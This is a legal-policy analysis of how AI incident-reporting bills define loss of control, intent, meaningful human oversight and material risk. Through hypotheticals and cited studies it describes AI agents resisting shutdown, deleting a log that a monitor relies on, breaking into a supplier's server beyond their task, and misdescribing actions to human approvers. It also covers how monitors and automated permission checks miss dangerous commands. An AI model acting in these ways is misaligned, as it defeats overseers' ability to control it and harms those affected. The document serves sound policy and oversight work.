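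When an AI's conduct is judged as if a person had done it, it is unclear what intent to assume that person had. Theft generally requires an intent to deprive the owner permanently, and theft by false pretense requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false. Extortion requires using force or fear to get something, and murder requires malice. Suppose an accounting agent, working alone, sends $9,000 of one customer's money to another customer with a similar name. If a clerk had made the payment, the bank's records would look the same whether it was a mistake, which is not a crime, or a deliberate favor to a friend, which is theft.

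If a court ignored the mental element, it would treat the agent's slip as theft, and the clause would then cover ordinary payment errors. To apply the mental element, the court would have to attribute one to the agent. It could ask what a jury would infer if a clerk had done the same things, since courts already infer human defendants' mental states from their conduct. Ashton quotes the trial judge in an English murder case, *R v Moloney*, who reminded the jurors that they could not take off the top of a man's head and look inside, so they had to go by what he did, what he said and the circumstances.

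Intent is easy to infer in extortion because the threat usually includes the demand. If a model emails a hospital asking for money in return for not publishing its patients' records, the purpose of the message is clear. Intent is harder to infer when models make mistakes that people don't. A clerk who invented a supplier's bank details would look like a fraudster, but a language model can invent them simply because it produces plausible text.

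A $9,000 error falls far below SB 53's harm threshold, so under that law the question matters only in disasters. An unsupervised agent running a waterworks might, for example, add far too much of a chemical and kill 120 people. A human operator who did this through gross carelessness might be guilty of involuntary manslaughter, but that crime isn't on SB 53's list. Murder is on the list, but it requires malice, which can include consciously disregarding a danger to life but doesn't include a plain blunder. If a court requires the mental element, the autonomy clause leaves out fatal mistakes by unsupervised agents, which are among the most obvious catastrophes for it to cover. The final SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have handled this case better because they included crimes of recklessness and gross negligence.

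SB 1047's drafting history shows how narrowing can make a clause harder to apply. The early text took in offences with no mental element at all. The comparison is simple for those, since the court need only look at what happened. The State of California's final text kept only crimes that require some degree of fault. That was a sensible way to drop trivial offences, but it dropped the easy comparisons with them. (Gross negligence is a partial exception, because a court can compare the conduct with that of a careful person without asking what anyone was thinking.)

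A drafter can remove the mental element by adding "whether or not the model had any state of mind", which is safe enough if the definition also sets a high harm threshold. Without such a threshold, it is better to describe the suspicious conduct directly, for example "transfers property without the owner's authorisation and hides the transfer".

### Whether a model can intend anything

Legal scholars disagree about what method a court should use if it has to attribute a mental state to a model. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do, and that the law already has two ways to handle this. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ask whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable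 care.

Ayres and Balkin base their argument on why the law considers what a defendant actually thought. One reason is to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making online threats had some awareness that his messages were threatening, because otherwise people might be afraid to speak lawfully. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be scared out of speaking. They conclude that a company should not get a more lenient standard by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

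This is a persuasive approach to compensating victims, but reading the human-crime comparison this way would undo the narrowing. Misdirected payments are a foreseeable result of letting language models handle accounts, so the presumption would turn the $9,000 slip into an intended taking. This need not trouble Ayres and Balkin, who want the people behind the program to bear its risks whatever the program was doing. They compare a chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone to a defectively designed product, and reject the comparison with a malicious journalist. But a drafter who wants to separate evasion from malfunction needs a different test.

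Ashton tries to define intent for AI by translating the criminal law's definitions into terms that could fit an algorithm. He assumes that an agent without a human brain can have intent, but it must be able to choose between actions, predict their effects, and prefer some results to others. The intended result need not be likely, since an assassin who hits a target with a shot that would probably miss still intended to hit it.

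*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of intent that an investigator can test. An agent that takes action *a* intended the outcome *o* if some other action *a′* would be just as good for the agent once *a′* was guaranteed to bring about *o* as well. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if the insurer were going to pay regardless. Destroying the car was a side effect, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

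None of this requires a model to have feelings or an inner life. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a way to identify AI agents so that they can be held liable, responds to the charge of anthropomorphism by saying that it uses words like "want" in a purely behaviourist sense. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) takes the opposing philosophical view. It distinguishes a mind's own intentionality from the "derived" intentionality that outsiders attribute to a system, and it holds that moral responsibility requires more than helping to cause something.

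That may well be right, and it would be a serious objection to criminally punishing a model. It matters much less for a reporting clause, which assigns the model no blame. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) makes use of this difference by separating a system's legal status from how its conduct is attributed. It proposes a list of factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) similarly uses goal-directedness as a stand-in for a culpable mental state. A judge with months to hear evidence could use either approach, but a compliance officer with 72 hours would find a list of factors much harder to use.

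*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws. O'Keefe et al. observe that the legal system has always directed its commands at humans, even when it protects animals. An agent designed to obey the law against theft needs a definition of theft that applies to agents, including some equivalent of the mental element. If lawyers and engineers worked out that equivalent, courts could also use it to apply SB 53's comparison.

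### A goal that nobody intended

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill on kill switches, an incident counts as loss of control only if the AI system was pursuing an unintended goal. This excludes failures in which the system wasn't pursuing any goal, such as the billing bug. To apply the definition, someone has to establish what the system was pursuing and what the developer or operator had wanted.

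Human intent is harder to establish than it looks. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case that Ashton discusses, a trading program made deals at about 250 times the market rate after an exchange's software failed. The exchange wanted the deals cancelled as a mistake that the other side must have known about. Because the program always gave the same output for the same input, the court looked at what its programmer had known when he wrote it, and let the deals stand. A frontier model's developer never writes down the model's individual choices, so a court has no comparable moment to examine. The company can usually show only a general wish that the model be helpful and stay within the rules.

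The half that concerns the model depends on what counts as a goal. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that resists being switched off until it has fetched coffee. Under their definition, the robot intends every necessary step in its plan, including the resistance. If "goal" in the Kill Switch Act means only the final goal, the robot falls outside the general rule, because its owner did want coffee. If "goal" includes intermediate steps, the rule covers the robot, as well as the agent that deleted a database to clear disk space in the earlier test. The bill's example about subverting a shutdown mechanism suggests that steps count. That reading suits the sponsors' purpose, but it covers almost any agent that takes an unwanted step towards a wanted result.

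A definition that requires intent can also miss side effects. Suppose an agent switches off a monitoring tool because the tool slows down its work, and it can predict that nobody will then be able to watch it. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent did not intend to escape observation. Criminal law is often stricter. Someone who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money can't excuse the passengers' deaths as a side effect, because English law recognizes a form of intent called oblique intent, which covers such deaths. Ashton expects algorithms to cause harm as a side effect more often than as a goal. A drafter who writes "intentionally evades" should therefore say whether a predicted and nearly certain side effect counts as intended.

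Other items in the same bill cover both deliberate and accidental acts. One covers "sabotage of, or interference with" a lawful shutdown instruction. Sabotage implies a purpose but interference doesn't, and the item doesn't specify who must do it. Read literally, it covers a technician who accidentally interferes with a shutdown by unplugging the wrong cable.

### Telling evasion from error

Researchers have trouble with the same distinction. Summerfield and colleagues (2025), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticised the way studies infer "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers don't share. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers based large claims on striking anecdotes and described the animals' behaviour in human terms. The paper finds similar weaknesses in research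 on scheming, including too few control conditions and too little theory about what scheming is. It does not argue that models can't scheme, and a paper from 2025 can't show how often the models of late 2026 do. Incident investigators can still follow its advice by checking how a model behaves when it has nothing to hide before they decide that it was hiding something.

In some shutdown experiments, models have kept working despite an instruction to stop, which looked like self-preservation. Researchers have since found that ambiguous instructions can produce the same behaviour. For example, a model may be told to finish its tasks and also that it may be shut down, without being told which instruction takes priority. Making the priority explicit can greatly reduce the apparent resistance, though it hasn't always removed it. A log that records only "continued after stop instruction" therefore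 doesn't show whether the model evaded control or followed the wrong instruction.

### A deleted log

Suppose an agent upgrades a business's payments server overnight. In the morning the server works, but the agent has deleted the activity log that a monitoring tool reads. It could have done so to evade monitoring, by mistake, or because it was told to, and different people hold the facts needed to tell which.

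| Fact | What it suggests | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions said to delete all files over 1 GB, and the log was 3 GB | Obedience | The business |
| The disk was nearly full, and the agent deleted six other large files | Error | The business or its cloud provider |
| The agent mentioned the deletion in its final summary | Error or obedience | The business |
| The agent had read a page explaining that the monitor used this log | Evasion, but only weakly | Whoever kept the full transcript |
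| The agent first tried to remove only the lines showing a forbidden action | Evasion, strongly | Whoever has a backup of the log |
| The agent's written reasoning mentions avoiding detection | Evasion | Usually the developer, if it kept the reasoning |

The developer must report the incident but may have none of the first three facts, or no facts at all if the business runs a downloaded copy of the model. The regulator starts with only what the report contains. The deletion may also have destroyed the best evidence, so requiring a second copy of the log that the agent cannot reach would help regulators apply this clause more than any choice of adjective.

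When the records don't show why the agent deleted the log, the developer and the business can rerun the job together. Following Ward and colleagues' definition, they can take each possible reason for the deletion, arrange for the agent to get that result whether or not it deletes the log, and see whether it still does. They might restore the server from a snapshot and run each version 200 times.

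| Version of the job | If it wanted disk space | If it wanted to hide something |
|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | Deletes often | Deletes often |
| Plenty of free space | Deletes rarely | Deletes often |
| Full disk, monitor switched off, and the agent knows it | Deletes often | Deletes rarely |

An agent may have both reasons, in which case removing only one might not change its behavior. Ward and colleagues allow for this by guaranteeing several outcomes together, so a fourth version should have both free space and no monitor. A fifth, with clearer instructions about which files to keep, would test for obedience.

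The results would be evidence, but not proof. According to Ward and colleagues, behaviour reliably reveals an agent's own reasons only if the agent keeps choosing the best action as its circumstances change, which today's models don't always do. A model might also detect that it is in a rerun. If it deletes the log to hide something in 4 of 200 runs, the investigators have found a tendency but still don't know what happened on the night. It is also debatable whether a goal that appears in 2% of runs counts as a goal of the "covered technology".

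Developers can't run a model a thousand times and settle what the results show about its intent within the 72 hours that amended RAISE allows. A reporting duty should therefore be triggered by something a developer can see at once, such as a model deleting or altering, without authorisation, a record that a monitoring tool relies on. The words "without authorisation" exclude cases where the model did as it was told. Unintentional errors would still count, so the clause needs some other limit on trivial cases, but developers wouldn't have to establish intent before the deadline. They could address it in a follow-up report, and amended RAISE and SB 53 already let them amend a report when they learn more.

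A shutdown order does far more damage if the deletion was a mistake, so Congress could require the Secretary to have evidence of evasion before ordering a full shutdown. It could still allow a short suspension of the one account while the company runs its tests.

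## Narrowing by human oversight

Drafters can avoid disputes over what a model intended by asking whether people were overseeing it. Under SB 53's autonomy clause, a model's cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, counts only if it happened with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Lack of oversight looks easier to prove than intent, because people leave records when they approve or stop an action. But the California Legislature didn't define "meaningful", and a record that someone clicked "approve" doesn't show whether they read the request.

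### From "autonomously" to "no meaningful" oversight

California's first text of SB 1047, from February 2024, used the word "autonomously" without defining it. By March the bill described AI models as operating with "varying levels of autonomy", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill didn't specify which level counts. "Autonomously" clearly excludes a model that waits for a person to approve each step, but it's unclear whether it covers an agent whose user checks on it once an hour.

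The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) changed its harm definition to refer to "limited" oversight in the final text. This probably made the definition broader, because checking an agent once an hour is limited oversight on almost any reading. Only close supervision would have taken an agent outside the definition. The bill kept "autonomously" in its separate definition of a safety incident. Courts usually presume that different words in a statute have different meanings, so a developer would have had to apply two standards to the same agent.

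The real narrowing came from the word "meaningful". National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that the original RAISE Act applied the word only to intervention. SB 53 also applies it to oversight and supervision. Under SB 53's wording, an hourly look by the user may be enough to exclude the agent from the definition, provided that the user really checks something.

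Ordinary AI agents meet the oversight condition when nobody watches them. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a description of AI agents in general as making plans and acting "with little to no human oversight". SB 53's list of crimes and harm threshold exclude ordinary agents, while the oversight condition separates what a model does by itself from what a person does with it.

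### Where "meaningful" already has content

European data-protection law has dealt with sham human review for years. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. A company might try to escape the rule by having an employee confirm whatever the computer proposed. In joint guidance revised in 2018, national regulators said that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

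After Uber closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, the drivers challenged the closures in Amsterdam under Article 22. A district court accepted in 2021 that Uber's risk team had reviewed the cases, but the appeal court found in 2023 that the team's involvement was little more than symbolic.

Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

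These rulings are useful for SB 53 because under both rules human involvement takes an activity out of scope, so companies have a reason to exaggerate it. California also has its own test, in the state privacy agency's 2025 regulations on automated decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The regulations concern matters such as lending and hiring and don't bind a court reading SB 53, but a judge could easily borrow from them to define "meaningful".

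Borrowing from lending has limits, because a loan officer considers one applicant and one file, while an agent takes hundreds of small steps, most of them harmless. A bank that follows the computer 97% of the time may have stopped making its own decisions, but a programmer may approve 97% of an agent's commands because most of them were fine.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. A system can meet that standard while nobody is supervising it, so Article 14 gives drafters a good list of what a supervisor needs but no way to tell whether supervision took place at a particular time. A California bill, SB 833, would also impose a duty, in this case to put a human in the loop of AI systems in critical infrastructure. The bill's author complained that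 the state had no standardised approach to oversight there, in a statement that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. In March 2026, AGORA listed the bill as not yet enacted.

In 2013, the campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate about autonomous weapons. Governments still haven't agreed on a definition, and American policy uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead, so courts have no settled meaning to adopt. Nobody can approve each course correction of a missile, so much of the debate concerns a practical alternative, which is for people to set limits before launch on things such as the type of target, the area and the time. The Red Cross recommended such limits in 2021. The equivalent limits for an AI agent would cover the systems it can reach, the money it can spend and the hours it can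 run.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of its work), compared with 5% for newer users.

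Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users don't always interrupt for safety reasons. When Anthropic had its own model sort the reasons for interruptions, the largest group, 32%, was users supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, users stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

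The same study looked at businesses that build products on Anthropic's models. People had some involvement in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a software tool) on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. So at least a third of the tool calls on complex tasks had no human involvement that the classifier could detect, although a customer might have reviewed the work later.

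*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) found tighter supervision. In its survey of people who build agents for businesses, 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in. The two studies cover different products, and both predate much of 2026's growth in long-running agents.

Counting how often people approve requests is easier than measuring how well they judge them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which researchers replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

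The automated check also missed only six of the commands that the testers refused, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. This suggests that a tired human reviewer adds very little to a decent automated check, at least for dangers as obvious as these.

Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a developer's commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions but points out that the check still misses 11%.

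Research in other fields makes the low human figure easier to believe. Automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer's suggestion over one's own judgment, affects even experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced rated 80% correctly when it was right and 20% when it was wrong.

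In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. He also found that the policies make faulty systems look safe and shift blame to the people overseeing them. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it. Green was writing about public bodies that use algorithms to make decisions about people, but his argument applies even more strongly to an oversight exemption, because a weak one can take the event outside the law instead of leaving the company with some duty.

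### One task, 200 actions

Suppose a clerk asks an AI agent to collect missing invoices from suppliers. At the 140th of its 200 actions, the agent can't log in to one supplier's server, so it breaks in. The damage spreads until the incident meets every other condition in the clause, so whether the clause applies depends only on whether a person supervised the break-in.

The clerk could have supervised the agent by reading and approving each action, or by approving all 200 at three seconds apiece, which would take ten minutes. She could also have approved a plan at the start ("collect missing invoices from supplier portals") or read a summary at the end. The last three rows of the table use borrowed standards that wouldn't govern this agent.

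| Text | Read and approved each action | Approved each without reading | Approved the plan once | Read a summary afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024: "autonomously" | Supervised | Probably supervised | Probably not | Not supervised |
| SB 1047, August 2024: "limited" | Probably supervised | Not supervised | Not supervised | Not supervised |
| RAISE, as passed in 2025: "no meaningful human intervention" | Supervised | Arguable | Probably not | Not supervised |
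| SB 53, amended RAISE and FRONTIER Act: "no meaningful" oversight | Supervised | Arguable | Arguable | Probably not |
| GDPR guidance | Supervised | Not supervised | Not supervised | Not supervised |
| California privacy regulations | Supervised | Not supervised | Not supervised | Not supervised |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Supervised | Supervised, if she could understand and stop it | Supervised, if she could watch and stop it | Not supervised, if she had no way to step in |

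Her fast approvals are the hardest case under SB 53. Her lawyer would argue that she consented to every action and could have refused at any point. The counterargument is that "meaningful" must exclude some kinds of human oversight, and approving a command without reading it is the obvious candidate. If she was like Anthropic's testers, she had about a one-in-twenty chance of stopping action 140. The counterargument seems stronger, particularly since SB 53 must be liberally construed, but no court has ruled on it.

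Approving a plan involves less supervision than approving each action, but it may involve more thought. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans and 3% of its requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic. However, this clerk agreed to collecting invoices from portals, not to breaking into a server. The sensible reading is that approving a plan supervises only what the plan describes.

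The summary is probably not supervision under SB 53, which refers to a model "engaging in conduct" without oversight. That wording suggests that the oversight has to exist while the conduct is going on. This is uncertain because "oversight" can also take place afterwards. Congress, for example, oversees federal agencies largely by asking questions about what they have already done.

### What the condition leaves in and lets out

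The first worry about the oversight condition, that it narrows almost nothing, is correct for duties that concern a model as a whole. A developer assessing catastrophic risk under SB 53 has to consider what its model might do across all its users, and some of them will leave it unattended. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission requests switched off. Since August 2026, new sessions on most plans have used the automated check by default. A model capable of a catastrophic cyberattack stays within the definition even if one customer supervises it carefully.

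The oversight condition can make the definition far too narrow for some incidents. Suppose a criminal directs a frontier model through a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage, reading and approving every step. Because a human supervises the model throughout, SB 53's autonomy clause, read literally, doesn't apply. The final SB 1047 would have covered such an attack on critical infrastructure, because the California Legislature put those cyberattacks in a separate item with no oversight condition. SB 53 has only one item that covers cyberattacks, and the condition applies to all of it.

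This looks like a mistake. The definition is under-inclusive judged by the California Legislature's own findings for SB 53, which list AI-enabled hacking among the catastrophic risks that come from "malicious uses and malfunctions". The clause requires only that the supervision be human, though an official could argue that a criminal's supervision isn't "meaningful" because it restrains nothing.

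The condition also rewards the wrong kind of supervision. A company that replaces its tired human approvers with an automated check may catch six times as many dangerous commands, but it has reduced the *human* oversight of its agents. If an agent later does serious harm, the company is more likely to have a reportable incident than a competitor whose staff routinely clicked "approve". This incentive is weak under SB 53 because of the law's harm threshold, but it would be strong in a bill without one.

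Finally, as with the deleted log, the customer usually holds the evidence that the developer needs for its report. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that appears to run alone may have a human reviewer in a customer's system that Anthropic can't see. A developer with 72 hours to report may not get an answer from the customer in time. It would be safer to require the developer to report first and let it claim the exclusion when it has the evidence.

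### Sharper wording

The analogues agree fairly well on what a supervisor needs: information, competence, time and the authority to stop the system. A drafter could turn them into a definition:

> A person supervised the conduct if, before it took effect, that person
> (a) received an accurate description of the conduct and what it would affect;
> (b) had the training to recognise the danger;
> (c) took enough time to assess it; and
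> (d) had the authority and the technical means to stop the conduct.

This gives clearer answers for the clerk. Approving the plan fails (a), because the plan didn't mention a break-in. Reading the summary fails (d), because the break-in had already happened. Approving 200 actions in ten minutes fails (c). The verb in (c) matters, because a clerk who "had" enough time would pass even if she never used it. The word "accurate" in (a) excludes approval based on a misleading description, such as an agent describing a server break-in as "retrieving invoice". Separate software should write the description where possible, since a deceptive agent could otherwise mislead a human into approving its actions.

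"Enough time" is still vague. A minimum of 30 seconds per action would be clear, but 200 actions would then take the clerk an hour and 40 minutes, and she could let the time pass without reviewing anything. It is better to require fewer reviews. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample of business use were irreversible, which would be one or two in a task of 200. A drafter could require individual approval only for actions that are irreversible or reach outside the systems the user has assigned to the agent. The break-in would need approval because it reaches outside those systems, and the clerk would be much less tired when she reviewed it.

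Anthropic opposes laws that require approval of every action an agent takes, and would instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and so benefits from this view, but its own data support the objection to requiring approval every time. Being "in a position to" intervene is a reasonable standard for a duty to build a stop button, but it is too lenient for an exclusion, because a user asleep with a phone nearby arguably meets it.

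A legislature could follow Green and make the exclusion depend on evidence. A company that wanted to rely on its reviewers would plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in their work and record how many they caught. If they caught 80 of 100, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 72% and 88%, which is precise enough for this purpose. Most companies whose staff approve actions one at a time would fail if the required rate were anywhere near 80%. The clause would then treat nearly all agents as unsupervised, and the legislature would have to rely on the definition's other conditions to exclude harmless agents.

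The same test could let automated checks count if the drafter deleted "human" and required outsiders to run the test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic dangerous actions. The check missed 12% of the actions at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't show how often the check fails in normal use. A legislature should be wary of counting a developer's model as a check on its other models, since both might make the same mistakes.

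A drafter may not need all this for a definition with a high harm threshold. If the aim is to separate a model's own acts from a person's, the clause can cover conduct "that no person knowingly directed or approved". The clerk who clicked without reading didn't knowingly approve a break-in, so the clause would apply to her agent. It wouldn't apply to the criminal's attack, which needs its own item, as in SB 1047. Investigators would have to establish what the clerk knew, but after a billion-dollar disaster they would have months to do so, and questioning her would be more useful than questioning the agent.

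## Narrowing by harm, materiality and context

A high harm threshold excludes more trivial events than any wording about intent or supervision. But most of these texts set the threshold for a risk, not for harm that has already happened, so counting deaths and dollars isn't enough to apply it. Somebody must also decide how likely a disaster has to be before the clause applies, and drafters usually say only that the risk must be "material".

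### Harm floors

A harm floor is the minimum number of casualties or amount of damage that a clause requires. The table includes two proposals from Anthropic: the policy framework it published in June (Anthropic, 2026), and a draft federal bill that it circulated in Congress and that Politico published in October. The draft's figures come from *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

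| Provision | People | Money | Must the harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024: critical harm | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | No |
| RAISE, as passed in 2025: critical harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | No |
| SB 53 and FRONTIER Act: catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion | No |
| SB 53 and Anthropic's framework: loss-of-control incident | One death or injury | Irrelevant | Yes |
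| Kill Switch Act: unintended conduct | 10 deaths | $100 million | Yes |
| Kill Switch Act: loss-of-control scenario | None | None | No |
| FRONTIER Act: loss-of-control incident | None | None | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill: blocking a model | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion | No, but the risk must be imminent |

The floor of 10 deaths is lower than SB 53's 50 casualties, but it counts only deaths, and only after they have happened. An accident that killed nine people and seriously injured 500 would not qualify unless it also caused at least $100 million in economic damage. Under SB 53, a foreseeable and material risk of the same accident could qualify before the accident happened.

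The texts also differ in which financial losses they cover. Suppose an unsupervised agent attacks a card-payment network and takes it offline for a day, costing shops $3 billion in sales. Those losses are plainly "economic damages", the term used in the Kill Switch Act. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover damage to or loss of property, and sales a shop expected to make are arguably not its property.

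MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an early version of SB 53 with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A thousand linked evasions costing $2 million each could have met that threshold. The enacted law lowered the number of casualties to 50 but kept only the words "single incident", which makes the threshold easier to meet with one large accident and harder to meet with a long series of small ones.

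Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* gives the bill's harm threshold as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The bill didn't specify how many casualties counted as "mass", so a developer could only guess whether eight deaths would qualify. New York's legislators removed that doubt by setting the threshold at 100 casualties.

### Three uses of "material"

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), uses "material" in its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident but doesn't define it. A catastrophic risk is a material risk that the developer's activity will materially contribute to the harm. Deception of the developer is a critical safety incident only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception provision therefore applies the undefined term three times, requiring a material increase in a material risk of a material contribution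 to the harm.

"Materially contribute" is the easiest of these to apply, because it concerns causation. It excludes disasters in which the model's part was incidental, such as correcting the spelling in a terrorist's manifesto. A model that wrote the malware that shut down a hospital clearly contributed materially, but lawyers could argue either way about one that only drew up the attackers' timetable. A California judge would probably borrow from negligence law, where a cause must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. On that reading the phrase excludes little, but its meaning is fairly predictable.

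A "material risk" is harder to interpret, because "material" then sets how probable a disaster must be. American courts have dealt with that question most often in securities law, which bars companies from misleading investors about material facts.

### Probability times magnitude

*TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) concerned what a company must tell shareholders before they vote. The Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. It rejected a looser test, under which a fact was material if a shareholder *might* consider it important, partly because companies afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivial information. Many objections to incident reporting are based on the same concern about too much trivial information.

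*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) applied the test to an event that might never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied merger talks that were under way, and shareholders who had sold too cheaply sued. The Court held that the importance of a possible merger depends on both how probable it is and how large it would be for the company. It refused to adopt a bright-line rule, such as treating talks as immaterial until the two sides had agreed on price and structure.

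The formula gives a clear ranking when the numbers are known. Suppose a model gets round its developer's controls on two occasions. The first evasion creates a one-in-a-million chance of $1 trillion in damage, and the second a one-in-ten chance of $1 million:

> First evasion: 0.000001 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $1,000,000
>
> Second evasion: 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

The remote catastrophe is ten times as important as the likely nuisance. SB 53 excludes the second evasion however likely its harm is, because $1 million is a thousandth of the law's minimum. The first evasion's potential harm is far above that minimum, so whether it counts depends on whether a one-in-a-million chance is "foreseeable and material".

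Multiplying probability by damage doesn't settle whether a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion-dollar disaster is material, because the law sets no cut-off. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 billion in damage has the same expected cost, $1 million, and many people would call that risk material. A judge who agreed would need a reason to treat the one-in-a-million chance differently. However, *Basic* measures an event against the whole of a company's activity, and $1 million is under 0.2% of the revenue of any large developer under SB 53. But most of the harm from a trillion-dollar disaster would fall on people outside the company. Two careful lawyers could know both the probability and the damage and still disagree about whether the risk is material, so the clause is vague in the strict sense.

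In practice nobody knows the figures either. For mergers, courts applying *Basic* can look to evidence such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers, and thousands of past deals show how often talks succeed. But no AI model has caused $1 trillion in damage. If three experts put the chance at one in 10,000, one in a million and one in a billion, the expected damage is $100 million, $1 million or $1,000. If the chance is below one in ten million, the second evasion matters more than the first.

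Testing can't close a gap that wide, because a developer would need about three million independent trials without a disaster to rule out a chance greater than one in a million with 95% confidence, and no test reproduces the conditions in which the disaster would occur. The developer can therefore choose in good faith an estimate that happens to make the evasion immaterial. If the state sues over a missing report, it has to show that the estimate was wrong.

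The securities cases do prevent a company from dismissing evidence just because it is weak. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had received reports of users losing their sense of smell. The Court unanimously rejected its argument that the reports were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant. A developer that had seen its model evade controls four times would likewise have trouble arguing that four incidents were too few to be material.

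These cases also fit SB 53's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk better than they fit its references to material risk. A court can ask what a reasonable reader of a statement would want to know, but a risk has no reader. The best substitute is probably an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, though the law doesn't specify a reader.

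A drafter could avoid much of this by tying "material" to existing written thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the clause could treat a risk as material when a model crosses one of them. This would let developers set their own test, so an official would need the power to reject thresholds that were too high.

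The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill on frontier oversight, requires licensed auditors to assess whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which makes the probability and magnitude of harm part of the standard. If a model's benefits were worth $50 billion, a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage would be acceptable because the expected cost is $1 billion, but a chance above 1 in 20 would not. This standard is clearer than "material" about what to weigh, but it adds a second uncertain estimate, that of the benefits, and a developer with optimistic forecasts would pass more easily.

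### Demonstrable and material increases

A condition about increased risk can narrow a very broad list of events. SB 1047 listed four kinds of safety incident, the last of which was unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. New York's original RAISE Act shortened that last kind to "unauthorized use of a frontier model", according to a summary by the law firm Hunton. By itself, that wording would cover an employee who used a colleague's password for a harmless task. The Act excluded such cases by requiring demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

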